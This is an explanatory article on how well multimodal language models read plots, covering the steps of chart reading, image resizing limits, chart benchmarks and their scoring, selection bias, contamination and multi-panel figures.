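# How accurately multimodal language models read plots

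## What reading a plot requires and how a language model sees one

A vision-language model, also called a multimodal language model, is a language model that accepts images as well as text. A researcher might upload a figure from a paper and ask such a model for a value, or a data-analysis program might draw a chart and pass it to the model for comment. A plot, or chart, is a picture in which position, length, colour or area stands for data. Its bars, points, lines and slices are called marks. To answer a question about a plot, a model has to turn marks back into numbers, or into a statement about numbers, and it can make mistakes at several steps.

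Researchers first documented most of these failures in GPT-4-class models, the generation released between 2023 and early 2025 that includes OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5. OpenAI has since released the GPT-5 series and then GPT-6 Astra, whose debut Axios reported on 3 September 2026 (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). InfoQ (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash among GPT-6 Astra's competitors, and Google now offers a Gemini 4 family.

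### The steps of reading

Suppose a figure has twelve panels, and panel (b) plots yearly electricity use in two towns. A solid blue line stands for Ashby and a dashed orange line for Brook. The horizontal axis runs from 2015 to 2024, the vertical axis from 0 to 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh) with a tick every 10. Someone asks whether Brook used more electricity than Ashby in 2020, and by how much. The answer takes six steps:

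1. Panel finding: pick panel (b) out of the twelve.
2. Legend matching: connect "Brook" to the dashed orange line and "Ashby" to the solid blue one.
3. Point location: follow each line to the place above 2020.
4. Axis conversion: turn the height of each point into a value. The orange point lies six tenths of the way from the 30 tick to the 40 tick, so it stands for 36 GWh. The blue point lies just above the 30 tick, at 31.
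5. Comparison: 36 is more than 31, by 5.
6. Conclusion: state that Brook used about 5 GWh more than Ashby in 2020.

Some questions don't require every step. If the person had asked only which town used more, the model could have answered by seeing that the orange point is higher, without reading the axis. Bendeck and Stasko (2024) found this difference in *An Empirical Evaluation of the GPT-4 Multimodal Language Model*, which gave GPT-4V a visualization test designed for people. On one bar chart, the model could not give the value of Japan's bar, which people find easy, but it correctly counted the bars shorter than Thailand's, which people find harder. Counting the shorter bars requires many comparisons but no exact values.

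Each step can also fail on its own. In *Chartography* (2026), a benchmark of professional charts, models often selected the correct curve but misjudged its position. One frontier model followed the right percentile curve on a child-growth chart but reported 101.5 cm where the curve was at about 101.0. Point location failed in another task, which used a Sankey diagram, a chart that shows flows as bands of varying width. Every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed the three thinner ones beside it. For legend matching, the survey *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (2026) describes legend-series confusion, in which a model reads the legend's words correctly but matches a colour or marker to the wrong data series.

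An early error usually carries through to the final answer. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026) describes models that understood the task, misread a colour or a value, and then reasoned correctly from it to a wrong conclusion. Sometimes the misread value doesn't appear in the model's output, and the error shows only in the faulty comparison. Someone checking an answer about Ashby and Brook therefore learns more from the two values the model read than from its conclusion.

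*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) tested axis conversion in a controlled experiment. It asked two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, for 5,932 exact values from 500 plain, generated bar charts, and both got about 97% right. The researchers then altered one element at a time and counted how often a model read both the original and the altered chart correctly. This rate was about 95% when they changed the bar's height, the legend or the category labels, but when they changed the axis scale it fell to 72% for Qwen and 85% for InternVL. Nothing else in the picture had changed, so the drop points to the axis. The charts had at most three series and an axis that started at zero, so these percentages are a poor guide to accuracy on figures in real papers.

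### Copying a number and estimating one

Many charts print each mark's value beside it as a data label. The model can then find the right mark and copy the number without using the axis, which is a task of reading text. Without a label, it has to estimate the value from the mark's position, as with the 36 GWh above. The two tasks can look identical in a transcript because both end in a number.

Multimodal language models tend to read a chart's text better than its visual marks. Keith-Norambuena (2026), in *Toward a Machine Bertin*, argues that these models get much of their information from the text and use the marks as a supplement, whereas human readers get the main information from the marks and use the text to confirm it. Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, found an extreme case in a small pilot test for their study of GPT-4 and Gemini, in which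 they asked models to recover the data table behind a chart. On simple bar charts without printed values, the models failed to extract precise data in all five attempts, with or without grid lines. On charts with printed values, the models relied on the labels even when these did not match the bars, so Hong and colleagues removed the labels from their main test. Those models date from early 2024, but newer ones have the same weakness. *ChartFI* (2026), which evaluated GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash among others, reports that models often misread bar heights and line positions, especially where data labels are absent, and that these misreadings lead to errors about trends and comparisons.

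Reading a point that lies exactly on a labelled tick has elements of both tasks. The model must still line the point up with the axis, but the answer is one of the numbers printed there. If Brook had used exactly 40 GWh, a model could have answered correctly by choosing the nearest tick label, without interpolating. A correct value from a labelled chart, or from a point on a tick, is therefore poor evidence that the model can read a value between ticks.

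### From pixels to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces of text that it represents as vectors (lists of numbers). An image must also be converted into vectors before the model can use it. First the service shrinks the image if it exceeds a size limit. Then the software cuts it into small squares called patches. A component called the vision encoder computes a vector for each patch and combines information across patches, and an adapter converts the results into vectors of the length the language model uses.

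*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant et al., 2025) describes two ways of joining these vectors to the text. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 place them in the prompt as additional tokens alongside the words of the question. LLaMA-3.2 keeps them separate, and layers inside the language model access them through cross-attention. In both designs, the language model receives the vectors, not the pixels.

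Among the open-weight models that Niu and colleagues studied, Qwen2.5-VL received each chart at 1,344 × 1,344 pixels and split it into a 96 × 96 grid of patches. It then merged these into a 48 × 48 grid of image tokens, each covering a square 28 pixels wide. InternVL3.5 received the same charts at 448 × 448 pixels and represented each with only 16 × 16 tokens.

Keith-Norambuena points out that a bar reaches the model as a collection of patches that it must put together. A legend in the corner lies many patches away from the line it explains, and the model has to learn to connect them. Heights are also difficult to read, because a patch can be taller than the difference that matters. If ticks 10 GWh apart lie 45 pixels apart in the resized image, a 28-pixel patch spans about 6 GWh, and the points for Ashby and Brook could fall in patches of the same row. The model can then tell them apart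 only if the vectors record where each line runs inside its patch.

To find out where that information gets lost, Tartaglini and colleagues gave three open-weight models simple scatter plots of 1 to 16 points and asked for coordinates, distances, counts and averages. They also trained linear probes, small classifiers that estimate a quantity from a model's internal vectors. Even when a model gave wrong coordinates, the probes could recover the right ones from the vision encoder. When the researchers supplied correct coordinates as text, the models did much better on questions about one or a few points. So the encoder's vectors contained the position, and the error arose in passing it to the language model.

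*On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) attributes more of the failure to the encoder. It also separates what the encoder fails to represent from what the language model fails to extract. Further training improved extraction, but the encoder remained a critical bottleneck. This finding may be compatible with the scatter-plot result, because those plots had large, well-separated marks on an 8 × 8 grid, which an encoder can represent more easily than the crowded detail of ordinary charts. A probe also shows only that information is present, and the language model may be unable to use it.

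### How much a large figure shrinks

Model makers set different limits on image size. For GPT-4o, OpenAI fits the image into a square of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels and then, if the shorter side still exceeds 768 pixels, shrinks that side to 768. For its newer models, OpenAI sets limits in patches of 32 × 32 pixels. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 2,500 patches at the detail setting "high". At "original", and by default, it keeps the image at full size (up to 65,535 pixels a side), but the service rejects any image above 30,000 patches. In an example for GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6,000 × 6,000 pixel image fails at "original" because it needs 35,344 patches, but fits at "high" after shrinking.

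Anthropic's *Vision* lists two tiers of image size limits, each with a maximum number of 28 × 28 pixel patches and a maximum long edge. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 patches and a long edge of 2,576 pixels. All other Claude models accept up to 1,568 patches and a long edge of 1,568 pixels. The service shrinks a larger image to the biggest size that meets both limits, and according to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the patch limit usually determines that size.

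Suppose the twelve-panel figure fills a page area of 7.2 × 9 inches and is exported at 600 dots per inch, so it measures 4,320 × 5,400 pixels. Its tick labels are in 6-point type, and since a point is 1/72 of an inch, the type is 6/72 × 600 = 50 pixels high. The vertical axis of panel (b) is 1,000 pixels long, so 1 GWh takes up 20 pixels.

For GPT-4o, the first rule reduces the figure to 1,638 × 2,048 pixels and the second to 768 × 960. That is a factor of 768/4,320, or 0.178. The tick labels shrink from 50 pixels to 8.9, and 1 GWh from 20 pixels to 3.6. The same arithmetic for the other limits gives:

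| Model and setting | Figure after resizing (pixels) | Height of 6-point type (pixels) | 1 GWh on the axis (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 768 × 960 | 8.9 | 3.6 |
| Claude before 4.7 | 980 × 1,225 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 1,408 × 1,760 | 16.3 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,725 × 2,156 | 20.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 4,320 × 5,400 | 50.0 | 20.0 |

GPT-4o receives an image roughly as detailed as a scan of the page at 107 dots per inch. Digits are about seven tenths as tall as their type size, so those on the axis end up around 6 pixels tall, and a decimal point is about one pixel wide. A line drawn 1 point thick shrinks from 8 pixels wide to 1.5, which makes dashes and dots hard to tell apart.

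Google states its limits in tokens. Google's *Media resolution* lists about 1,120 tokens per image by default for Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, 280 at the lowest setting and 2,240 at the highest. If the default number of tokens covers the twelve-panel figure evenly, each token represents a square about 144 pixels wide in the original, or 7 GWh on the axis. A PDF page gets 560 tokens by default, half as many as a separate image. Google's *Image understanding* also gives a rough formula for dividing images into tiles, without specifying which models it applies to. Under that formula, the figure would become four tiles of 768 × 768 pixels, at about 27% of the original scale.

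*Know When to Zoom* (2026) measured the smallest text that models could read on canvases of different sizes, defined as the size at which they got half of the text right. A Claude Sonnet model needed text 4.2 pixels high on the 1,024-pixel canvas and 12.0 pixels high on the 8,000-pixel canvas, measured before resizing. A Gemini Flash model at its default resolution needed 4.2 and 13.2 pixels. The 50-pixel labels in the example are well above these thresholds, though half right is a low standard for reading an axis. Recent models should be able to read most of the labels in a figure exported this sharply, but resizing loses more of the fine position of the lines. Sending panel (b) alone avoids much of this loss, because at 1,440 × 1,350 pixels it fits within the limits of Claude 4.7 and later models without resizing.

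### What the makers warn about

OpenAI warns that its models may struggle with graphs where colours or line styles (solid, dashed or dotted) vary, have trouble with precise spatial localization, and may give only approximate counts. It advises enlarging small text or using "original" detail. These warnings cover the steps of legend matching, point location and axis conversion. Bendeck and Stasko quoted the ones about line styles and localization from OpenAI's March 2024 documentation, when the model in question was GPT-4V. OpenAI now prints the warnings beside the size limits for GPT-6 Astra without distinguishing between models, so they are weak evidence about what the newest model gets wrong.

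Anthropic says that Claude's coordinates and localization are approximate and that Claude's counts may be off when an image contains many small objects. It recommends cropping or resizing a large image before upload, but warns against cropping out important context just to make the text bigger. In a multi-panel figure, that context could be a legend shared by all the panels. Google lists chart reading among the tasks that often need a medium or high resolution setting. None of the three companies gives an error rate for charts with this advice.

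## What published test scores say about accuracy

Most published measurements of chart-reading accuracy come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. The score depends on the model, but also on which charts the benchmark's makers picked, what they asked and which answers they accepted. In July 2026, the best score on CharXiv, which uses figures from scientific papers, was 93%, while the best score on Chartography, which uses charts from professional work, was 45%.

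### How four benchmarks choose charts and questions

ChartQA dates from 2022 and uses bar, line and pie charts from websites such as Statista and Pew Research. Its test portion has 2,490 questions about 1,509 charts, according to *CHART-6* (Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025). People wrote some of the questions and language models generated others.

Wang, Xia and colleagues, who introduced CharXiv in 2024, note that ChartQA's charts come from only four websites and look much alike. To see whether this uniformity inflated scores, they took 174 questions from ChartQA and two benchmarks of computer-generated charts, then wrote new questions about the same charts. The score of the open-weight model SPHINX V2 fell from 63.2% to 28.7% on the new questions, while proprietary models' scores changed little. SPHINX V2 had trained on the training portions of these benchmarks, so it had probably learned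 the style of their questions.

For CharXiv, Wang and colleagues took figures from preprints in eight academic subjects. Software picked out images that resembled charts, and from every ten candidates graduate students chose one chart that looked different from earlier choices. The team discarded near-duplicates and blurry or poorly labelled charts, which left 2,323 varied but fairly clean figures, and resized each to 1,024 pixels on its longer side. The average CharXiv figure is 996 × 702 pixels, which fits within the OpenAI and Anthropic size limits given earlier, so we can learn little from the benchmark about what a model loses when a service shrinks a large figure.

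Each CharXiv chart has four descriptive questions and one reasoning question. Descriptive questions cover basic elements, such as the title, the tick labels or the number of panels. One of the four has no valid answer because the chart lacks the element it refers to, and the model should recognise this. Reasoning questions require the model to combine or compare information in the chart. The students wrote the reasoning questions themselves or adapted suggestions from GPT-4V, and avoided anything that needed specialist knowledge.

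*ChartMuseum* (2025) argues that older benchmarks mostly reward reasoning about text. Thirteen computer science researchers wrote its 1,162 questions about 928 images from 184 websites. Some questions can be answered almost entirely from the chart's text, some are easiest to answer from the marks, some can be answered either way, and some require both. Scoring each group separately shows whether a model reads the marks or relies mainly on the text.

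Working professionals wrote the 100 tasks in *Chartography*, and three other experts checked each one. The charts include survival curves from medicine, candlestick charts of prices, contour maps and engineering design charts. Some tasks depend on unwritten conventions. In one, the model must find how wide a stone apron should be below a 48-inch drainpipe, for a flow lower than any on the pipe's curve. For flows that low, engineers use the curve's lowest plotted value, 26 feet, and add the pipe's 4-foot diameter to get 30 feet. Many models extended the curve instead, and one answered 44 feet. A failure on this task may therefore reflect missing engineering knowledge as well as errors in reading the chart.

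| Benchmark | Charts | Questions | Accepted answers | Best score without tools, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Bar, line and pie charts from four websites | By people and language models | Numbers within 5% | About 90% |
| CharXiv | Figures from preprints | Templates, plus one reasoning question per chart | A match with the key | 93% |
| ChartMuseum | Images from 184 websites | By researchers | A match with the key | 86% |
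| Chartography | Charts from professional practice | By working professionals | A range set for each chart, or a match with the key | 45% |

### Which answers the graders accept

An estimate from an unlabelled mark is rarely exact, so graders have to decide how much error to accept. ChartQA accepts numeric answers within 5% of the true value, a rule called relaxed accuracy. In *Chartography*, the expert who wrote each task sets the accepted range based on how precisely a professional can read that chart.

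The growth chart from the previous section shows the difference. The task is to read the 50th-percentile height of a four-year-old girl to the nearest 0.5 cm. The answer is 101.0 cm, and the expert accepts 100 to 101. Under a 5% rule, any answer from about 96 to 106 cm would be correct. The model that answered 101.5 cm would pass, and so would a model that followed a different percentile curve 4 cm away. Both answers are outside the expert's range.

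An expert's range can be looser than the 5% rule at one end and stricter at the other. On a wind-speed map where the answer is 150 mph, an expert might accept 140 to 150, while the 5% rule would accept 142.5 to 157.5. The rule would then reject a reading of 140, which the expert considers reasonable, and accept a reading of 155, which the expert considers wrong.

Under a percentage rule, the same reading error also counts for more when the true value is small. On the electricity chart, whose axis runs from 0 to 50 GWh, reading a point 1 GWh too high is a 2.8% error at 36 GWh but a 20% error at 5 GWh. The model would pass in the first case and fail in the second, although it misplaced both points by the same number of pixels. A model can also pass on individual values and still misjudge the difference between them. If it reads Brook's 36 GWh as 37 and Ashby's 31 GWh as 30, both readings are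 within 5%, but the difference comes out as 7 GWh instead of 5.

CharXiv and ChartMuseum mostly don't test whether a model can estimate values between ticks. *Chartography* describes CharXiv's answers as labelled values and ChartMuseum's as labelled values or comparisons. A model can therefore score well on both without being good at this kind of estimation.

CharXiv, ChartMuseum and Chartography all use a language model as a judge to compare each answer with the answer key. CharXiv's judge, GPT-4o, agreed with human graders on 98.5% of the 400 answers that Wang and colleagues checked. A judge can accept answers with small differences in notation. In answer-by-answer CharXiv data from the Stanford AIMS Lab, the correct answer to one question is a panel title ending in "IHR (t_3)", and GPT-4o's answer was marked correct even though it omitted the letter t.

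Chartography is stricter about answers with several parts, because one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong. If a model gets each value within range nine times in ten, and its errors are independent, it will get a three-part answer right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Twenty-one of the 100 tasks have more than one range to satisfy.

### What GPT-4V and GPT-4o could read

Early in 2024, Bendeck and Stasko gave GPT-4V the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), which has 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 types of chart. They asked each question three times and counted it as correct only if all three answers were right. GPT-4V got 28 questions right, got 16 wrong and skipped 9. After the test's penalty for wrong answers, it scored 19.67. The mean for people was 28.82, which puts GPT-4V at about the 16th percentile.

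GPT-4V's accuracy varied greatly by task. It correctly answered 4 of 5 questions about trends, 9 of 13 comparisons and 8 of 12 questions about highest or lowest values, but only 3 of 13 that asked for a specific value. It correctly answered none of the five questions about stacked bar charts. Eight of the nine skipped questions were about charts that use several colours to represent data.

These groups are small, but a larger set of questions showed the same pattern. Bendeck and Stasko asked GPT-4V 629 questions about 52 bar and line charts, accepting numbers within 5%. It got 31% right from the image alone and 87% when it also received the data. Without the data, it correctly answered 52% of questions about highest and lowest values but only 7% of those that required a calculation, such as a sum or difference. With the data, it got 96% of the calculations right. GPT-4V could do the arithmetic,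 so most of its calculation errors came from misreading the numbers on the chart. It answered all 18 questions about axes and titles correctly.

CharXiv's first results, from June 2024, show a similar gap between reading text and interpreting marks:

| Reader | Descriptive questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.1% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4V | 79.9% | 37.1% |
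| GPT-4o guessing without the chart | 19.9% | 10.8% |

Wang and colleagues also split the reasoning questions by type of answer. GPT-4o did best, at 61.6%, when the answer was a short phrase that did not have to appear in the chart, and worst, at 34.5%, when it was a number that did not have to appear there. But GPT-4o could guess 39.4% of the short-phrase answers without seeing the chart, so some of its success on those questions may not have come from reading the chart.

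Even on the descriptive questions, most models did badly at counting the labelled ticks on both axes. People counted them correctly 92.9% of the time and GPT-4o 59.8%, but 20 of the 24 models scored below 10%, close to the 5.4% that GPT-4o got by guessing. A model can therefore average 84.5% and still fail a simple task four times in ten.

### Comparisons with human readers

Verma and colleagues compared eight models with people on five tests originally made for people and a sample of 125 ChartQA questions. GPT-4V was the strongest model overall, but how far it trailed people depended on how the study scored unusable answers, such as a paragraph where the test required a single number. On the ChartQA sample, GPT-4V was 6 percentage points behind when such answers were left out, a gap that could have been due to chance, and 26 points behind when they were counted as wrong. The smaller gap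 is a better measure of how well the model reads charts, and the larger one is more relevant to a program that has to use every answer automatically.

On the VLAT, Verma and colleagues found that GPT-4V scored about 12 points below people, again a gap that could have been due to chance. That looks much better than the 16th percentile that Bendeck and Stasko reported for the same generation of model. Scoring explains at least part of the difference. Verma and colleagues averaged over ten attempts, so a question the model sometimes got right earned partial credit. Bendeck and Stasko gave no credit for such questions, and the guessing penalty lowered the score further. The two studies also compared the models with different groups of people.

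The models and people often made mistakes on different questions. For the usable answers to the ChartQA sample, the correlation between GPT-4V's accuracy on each question and people's was 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match. The same correlation between two halves of the human group would have been 0.89. A chart that looks easy to a person isn't necessarily easy for a model, so someone who checks only the difficult-looking charts will miss some of the errors.

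A human average is also a weak standard for important work. Verma and colleagues recruited participants through an online service, and CharXiv's were in-house volunteers or staff rather than specialists in each figure's subject. CharXiv's participants scored 80.5% on reasoning questions, which seems low for questions that need no specialist knowledge, and Wang and colleagues suspected grading problems or mistakes by the participants. A model that scores 93% is above that average but may still do worse than a careful reader. On ChartMuseum, people scored 93% overall and 98.2% on the visual questions.

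### How scores rose in 2026

ChartMuseum (2025) lists GPT-5-mini first on its leaderboard with 63.3% overall, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. GPT-5-mini correctly answered 89.4% of the text questions but only 52.6% of the visual ones. By July 2026 the best overall score had risen to 86%.

Chartography's first results, also from July 2026, cover 18 models in 30 configurations, because the researchers ran many models at two levels of reasoning effort. Each configuration attempted every task 20 times, and its score is the percentage of its 2,000 attempts that were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 45.0% at its maximum reasoning effort, and the other configurations scored between 9.0% and 39.5%. Surge AI, which created the benchmark, noted that the same frontier models scored 80–90% on several earlier chart benchmarks.

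Four months later, those results were out of date. The table combines the *Chartography* leaderboard of late November with figures from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, both without tools:

| Model | Surge AI's leaderboard | Anthropic's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 73.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 72.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.3% | 64.4% |
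| GPT-6 Sol | 53.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45% | – |

The best models now succeed in nearly three quarters of attempts, up from fewer than half. The order of the top four models means little, because less than 3 points separate them and the two companies' scores for the same model differ by up to 1.9 points.

The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty. *Chartography* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score a 95% margin of 1.1 points either way, which is too narrow to account for which 100 tasks the experts happened to write. If a model solved 45 tasks every time and failed the other 55 every time, a new sample of 100 similar tasks could move its score by about 10 points in either direction. Task choice is unlikely to explain the gap between 45% and 73%, but it might explain a gap of 5 points.

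Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 are 28.6 points apart in Anthropic's table, so a person should check the exact model name behind a score.

### How selecting questions changes the result

During development, the Chartography team ran each candidate task on frontier models and kept it only if at least one of them failed in a meaningful way. This made the benchmark difficult by removing the tasks that every model could do, so the score is not an estimate of how often a model misreads charts in a professional's daily work.

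Suppose five models each answer 90% of questions correctly, their errors are independent, and a benchmark keeps only the questions that at least one of them gets wrong. The benchmark will keep about 41% of the questions, and each model will score about 76% on it. If the models tend to fail on the same questions, their scores will be lower. If all five fail on exactly the same 10% of questions, the benchmark will contain only those questions and every model will score zero.

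Testing a new model on questions that an older one failed can also exaggerate progress. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (Yang and Chen, 2025) used 107 questions from *CHART-6* that GPT-4V had failed on every attempt and that the other models had also found hard. GPT-5 got more than 80% right on one of the five source tests and nearly 80% on the VLAT questions, though it still did poorly on two harder tests. Because of how the questions were chosen, GPT-4V's score on them was zero, so any other model could only match it or do better.

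Two models might each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, with independent errors. If a researcher keeps only the 30 questions that the older model failed, the older model will score 0% and the newer one about 70%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. The filter removes the questions that only the newer model failed.

Yang and Chen's other comparison, between GPT-5 and GPT-4o, is fairer because neither model was used to choose the questions. They used GPT-4o because OpenAI had retired the GPT-4V version from the earlier study. GPT-5 scored roughly 20 to 40 points higher than GPT-4o, and on the multiple-choice tests its odds of a correct answer were about four times as high. However, GPT-4o may share some of GPT-4V's weaknesses, which would still favour GPT-5. The study is good evidence that GPT-5 can answer many questions that GPT-4V could not, but its percentages don't measure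 how much better GPT-5 is on ordinary charts.

The same bias could affect Chartography's leaderboard. If its tasks were screened using models from early 2026, those models start at a disadvantage that later models do not share. But this can't explain the difference between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, because neither was in the July results. That difference is therefore better evidence of real progress than the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

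### Wrong answer keys and familiar questions

*Chartography* attributes many of the remaining errors on older benchmarks to faults in the answer keys. Surge AI has an interest in showing that the older benchmarks are exhausted, but Yang and Chen independently found a clear example. GPT-5 consistently failed only one of the questions they took from a graph literacy test for people. The key gave 25%, and GPT-5 answered 24%. When the researchers extended a line from the bars to the axis, it fell closer to 24%. The test required an exact match, but a 5% rule would have accepted both answers.

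Errors in a benchmark's answer key limit what a high score can show. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that reads every plot correctly scores about 95%, and the difference between a model at 93% and one at 95% may depend on which happens to give the same wrong answers as the key.

A test's questions may also be in a model's training data. *Section 6*, an online summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this was true of most of CharXiv's reasoning questions, along with their answers. Anthropic wrote variants of the questions to check whether this had affected scores. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the variants, and the other models in the comparison also did slightly better on the variants. Their scores should have dropped if they had relied heavily on memorised answers.

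The data company Mercor found the opposite with its extended version of CharXiv. GPT-5.5 scored 94.6% on the original and 82.7% on Mercor's version, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 92.1% to 82.9%. Memorised answers, harder new questions or stricter grading could each cause such a drop. Anthropic's result makes memorisation a less likely explanation, although it involved different models. Whatever the cause, 94.6% is too optimistic an estimate of how GPT-5.5 would do on new questions about similar figures. Chartography may develop the same problem, since Surge AI has published all of its tasks and answers.

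Scores for the same model can also change when a company changes its grading. According to *Section 6*, Anthropic replaced the language model that graded its image benchmarks because the old one had formatting failures, and then retested its earlier models. A new score and an older published one are comparable only if the grading was the same.

### Matching a score to a task

A benchmark is most useful for choosing a model when its questions resemble the intended use. CharXiv is the closest of the four to finding labels or comparing series in figures from papers. Chartography is more relevant to estimating values from unlabelled curves, although its difficult tasks will make a model look worse than it would on simpler charts. ChartMuseum's visual score is more useful than its overall score, because a model can raise the overall score by reading text well.

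These scores don't show how large the errors are. On the growth chart, answers of 101.5 cm and 150 cm both count as wrong, but only the second would badly mislead a doctor. The scores also don't show which charts the model will fail on.

A small test on one's own figures can fill part of the gap if the underlying data are available and the figures are not well known. But a model that reads 20 out of 20 values correctly could still have an error rate as high as 14%, because a model with that error rate has about a 5% chance of getting all 20 right. With 60 out of 60 correct, the upper limit falls to about 5%.

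## Finding the right panel, axis and line

A model can measure a height correctly and still give a wrong answer because it looked at the wrong panel, axis or line. In the electricity example, a model that swaps the two towns reports 31 GWh for Brook instead of 36. The number looks plausible because it is the correct value for Ashby, so someone who checks only whether a line passes through 31 in 2020 will find one.

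### Counting and finding panels

CharXiv's descriptive questions test many of these early steps. Wang and colleagues wrote 19 question templates and sorted them into five groups. In June 2024, GPT-4o trailed people by 2 percentage points on enumeration, such as listing the labels in a legend, and by 5 points on recognising patterns, including the layout of the panels. It trailed by 8 points on counting lines, legend entries or panels, and by 9 on titles, axis labels and the tick labels at the ends of an axis. It trailed by 33 points on the last group, which contains only the tick-counting question described earlier.

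The table gives the scores on individual questions for GPT-4o, GPT-4V and InternVL Chat V1.5, the strongest open-weight model in the first results:

| Question | GPT-4o | GPT-4V | InternVL Chat V1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the panels | 95.5% | 93.5% | 65.6% |
| Number of panels | 93.8% | 87.7% | 73.8% |
| Leftmost tick label, horizontal axis | 87.9% | 82.1% | 77.4% |
| Rightmost tick label, horizontal axis | 86.6% | 83.3% | 77.8% |
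| Lowest tick label, vertical axis | 84.3% | 73.1% | 60.2% |
| Highest tick label, vertical axis | 82.9% | 74.8% | 64.5% |
| Step between ticks, horizontal axis | 89.3% | 87.5% | 73.7% |
| Step between ticks, vertical axis | 77.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Number of lines | 84.2% | 79.5% | 54.8% |
| Names in the legend | 85.4% | 79.9% | 67.6% |

GPT-4o rarely miscounted panels, but weaker models of the same period often did. On one question in the Stanford AIMS Lab data, only 43% of the 37 models correctly counted the subplots in a figure that has just one.

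Models had more trouble finding things inside a panel when the figure had many panels. On figures with six or more, Wang and colleagues found that scores on descriptive questions dropped by 10–30% for proprietary models and 30–50% for open-weight ones. The questions gave the panel's position, for example "the subplot at row 2 and column 1", so the models didn't have to work out which panel was relevant. They only had to find it and separate its labels from its neighbours', though panels sometimes shared a legend or an axis. Scores on reasoning questions showed no clear relation to the number of panels. Even GPT-4o got fewer than half of those questions right, so mistakes at later steps may have hidden the effect.

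These descriptive questions are now close to solved. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 98.3% for the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in May 2026, above the 92.1% that people scored. The figure is second-hand and covers all the descriptive questions together, but with a score that high, the model is unlikely to make frequent errors about layout or tick labels when the question says where to look.

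In *Beyond Single Plots*, Efat, Song and Tavanapong (2026) tested nine models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without telling them which panel to use. Their benchmark, PolyChartQA, has 2,694 questions about 534 multi-panel figures from computer science papers, with 2,297 panels in total.

The paper's best-known result, a drop in accuracy of 27.4 percentage points, compares how GPT-4.1 did on questions it wrote with how it did on questions a person wrote. Both sets are about multi-panel figures, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of having many panels. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4.1 scored 86.9% on its own questions and 59.5% on the human ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped by 12 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 8. GPT-4.1 was the best of the three on its own questions and the worst on the human ones. The mix of questions also differed between the sets.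 Questions asking for specific data, on which all three models were least accurate, made up 27% of the human set and 14% of GPT-4.1's.

Efat and colleagues tested separately how extra panels affect accuracy. They asked each of 365 questions from an older dataset twice, first about the relevant chart alone and then about an image that merged it with other charts. The three proprietary models scored 27 to 37 points lower on the merged images. Some of this drop may come from the wording, because the researchers had replaced phrases like "first chart" with "chart". A question about the highest value in "the chart" may have several reasonable answers when the image contains three. A merged image is also larger, so a service may shrink it more. The result is a fair warning against uploading a whole figure with a vague question, but it probably overstates how much trouble models have finding a panel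 that the question clearly identifies.

### Correct readings of the wrong object

*CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about multi-panel scientific figures. Many of the questions required finding something in one panel and looking it up in another. For 251 questions, the study also graded the models' explanations, checking whether each model had identified the right object (such as a material or a group of animals) and whether it had read the evidence correctly. This lets us distinguish choosing the wrong object from misreading the evidence.

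One question was about the mouse group in a comparison of humans and mice. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B read the human group's plot instead and correctly found its longest bar.

The best model in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, identified the right object in 85% of its responses, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. It got the reading right in 80%, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. Models have improved at both steps, but reading is still the larger source of error. Some of Flash-Lite's other responses never made the object clear, so it chose the wrong object in fewer than 15%. The study mostly used small and mid-sized models, so the largest models of late 2026 may do better.

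Depending on the model, between 8% and 57% of correct answers came with an explanation that contained a factual error about the figure. With four options to choose from, a model can pick the right one after looking at the wrong evidence. Asking the model which panel, group and line it used can expose such a mistake, but only if someone checks the reply against the figure.

### Reading the ends of an axis

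In the CharXiv table, all three models did worse on the vertical axis than on the horizontal one. GPT-4o was 12 percentage points less accurate on the vertical axis when identifying the step between ticks. It also named the horizontal axis correctly 84.8% of the time and the vertical axis 73.8%. Wang and colleagues don't explain this difference. It may be partly because vertical axis titles usually run sideways, or because in a row of panels one panel's vertical axis is right next to its neighbour's marks.

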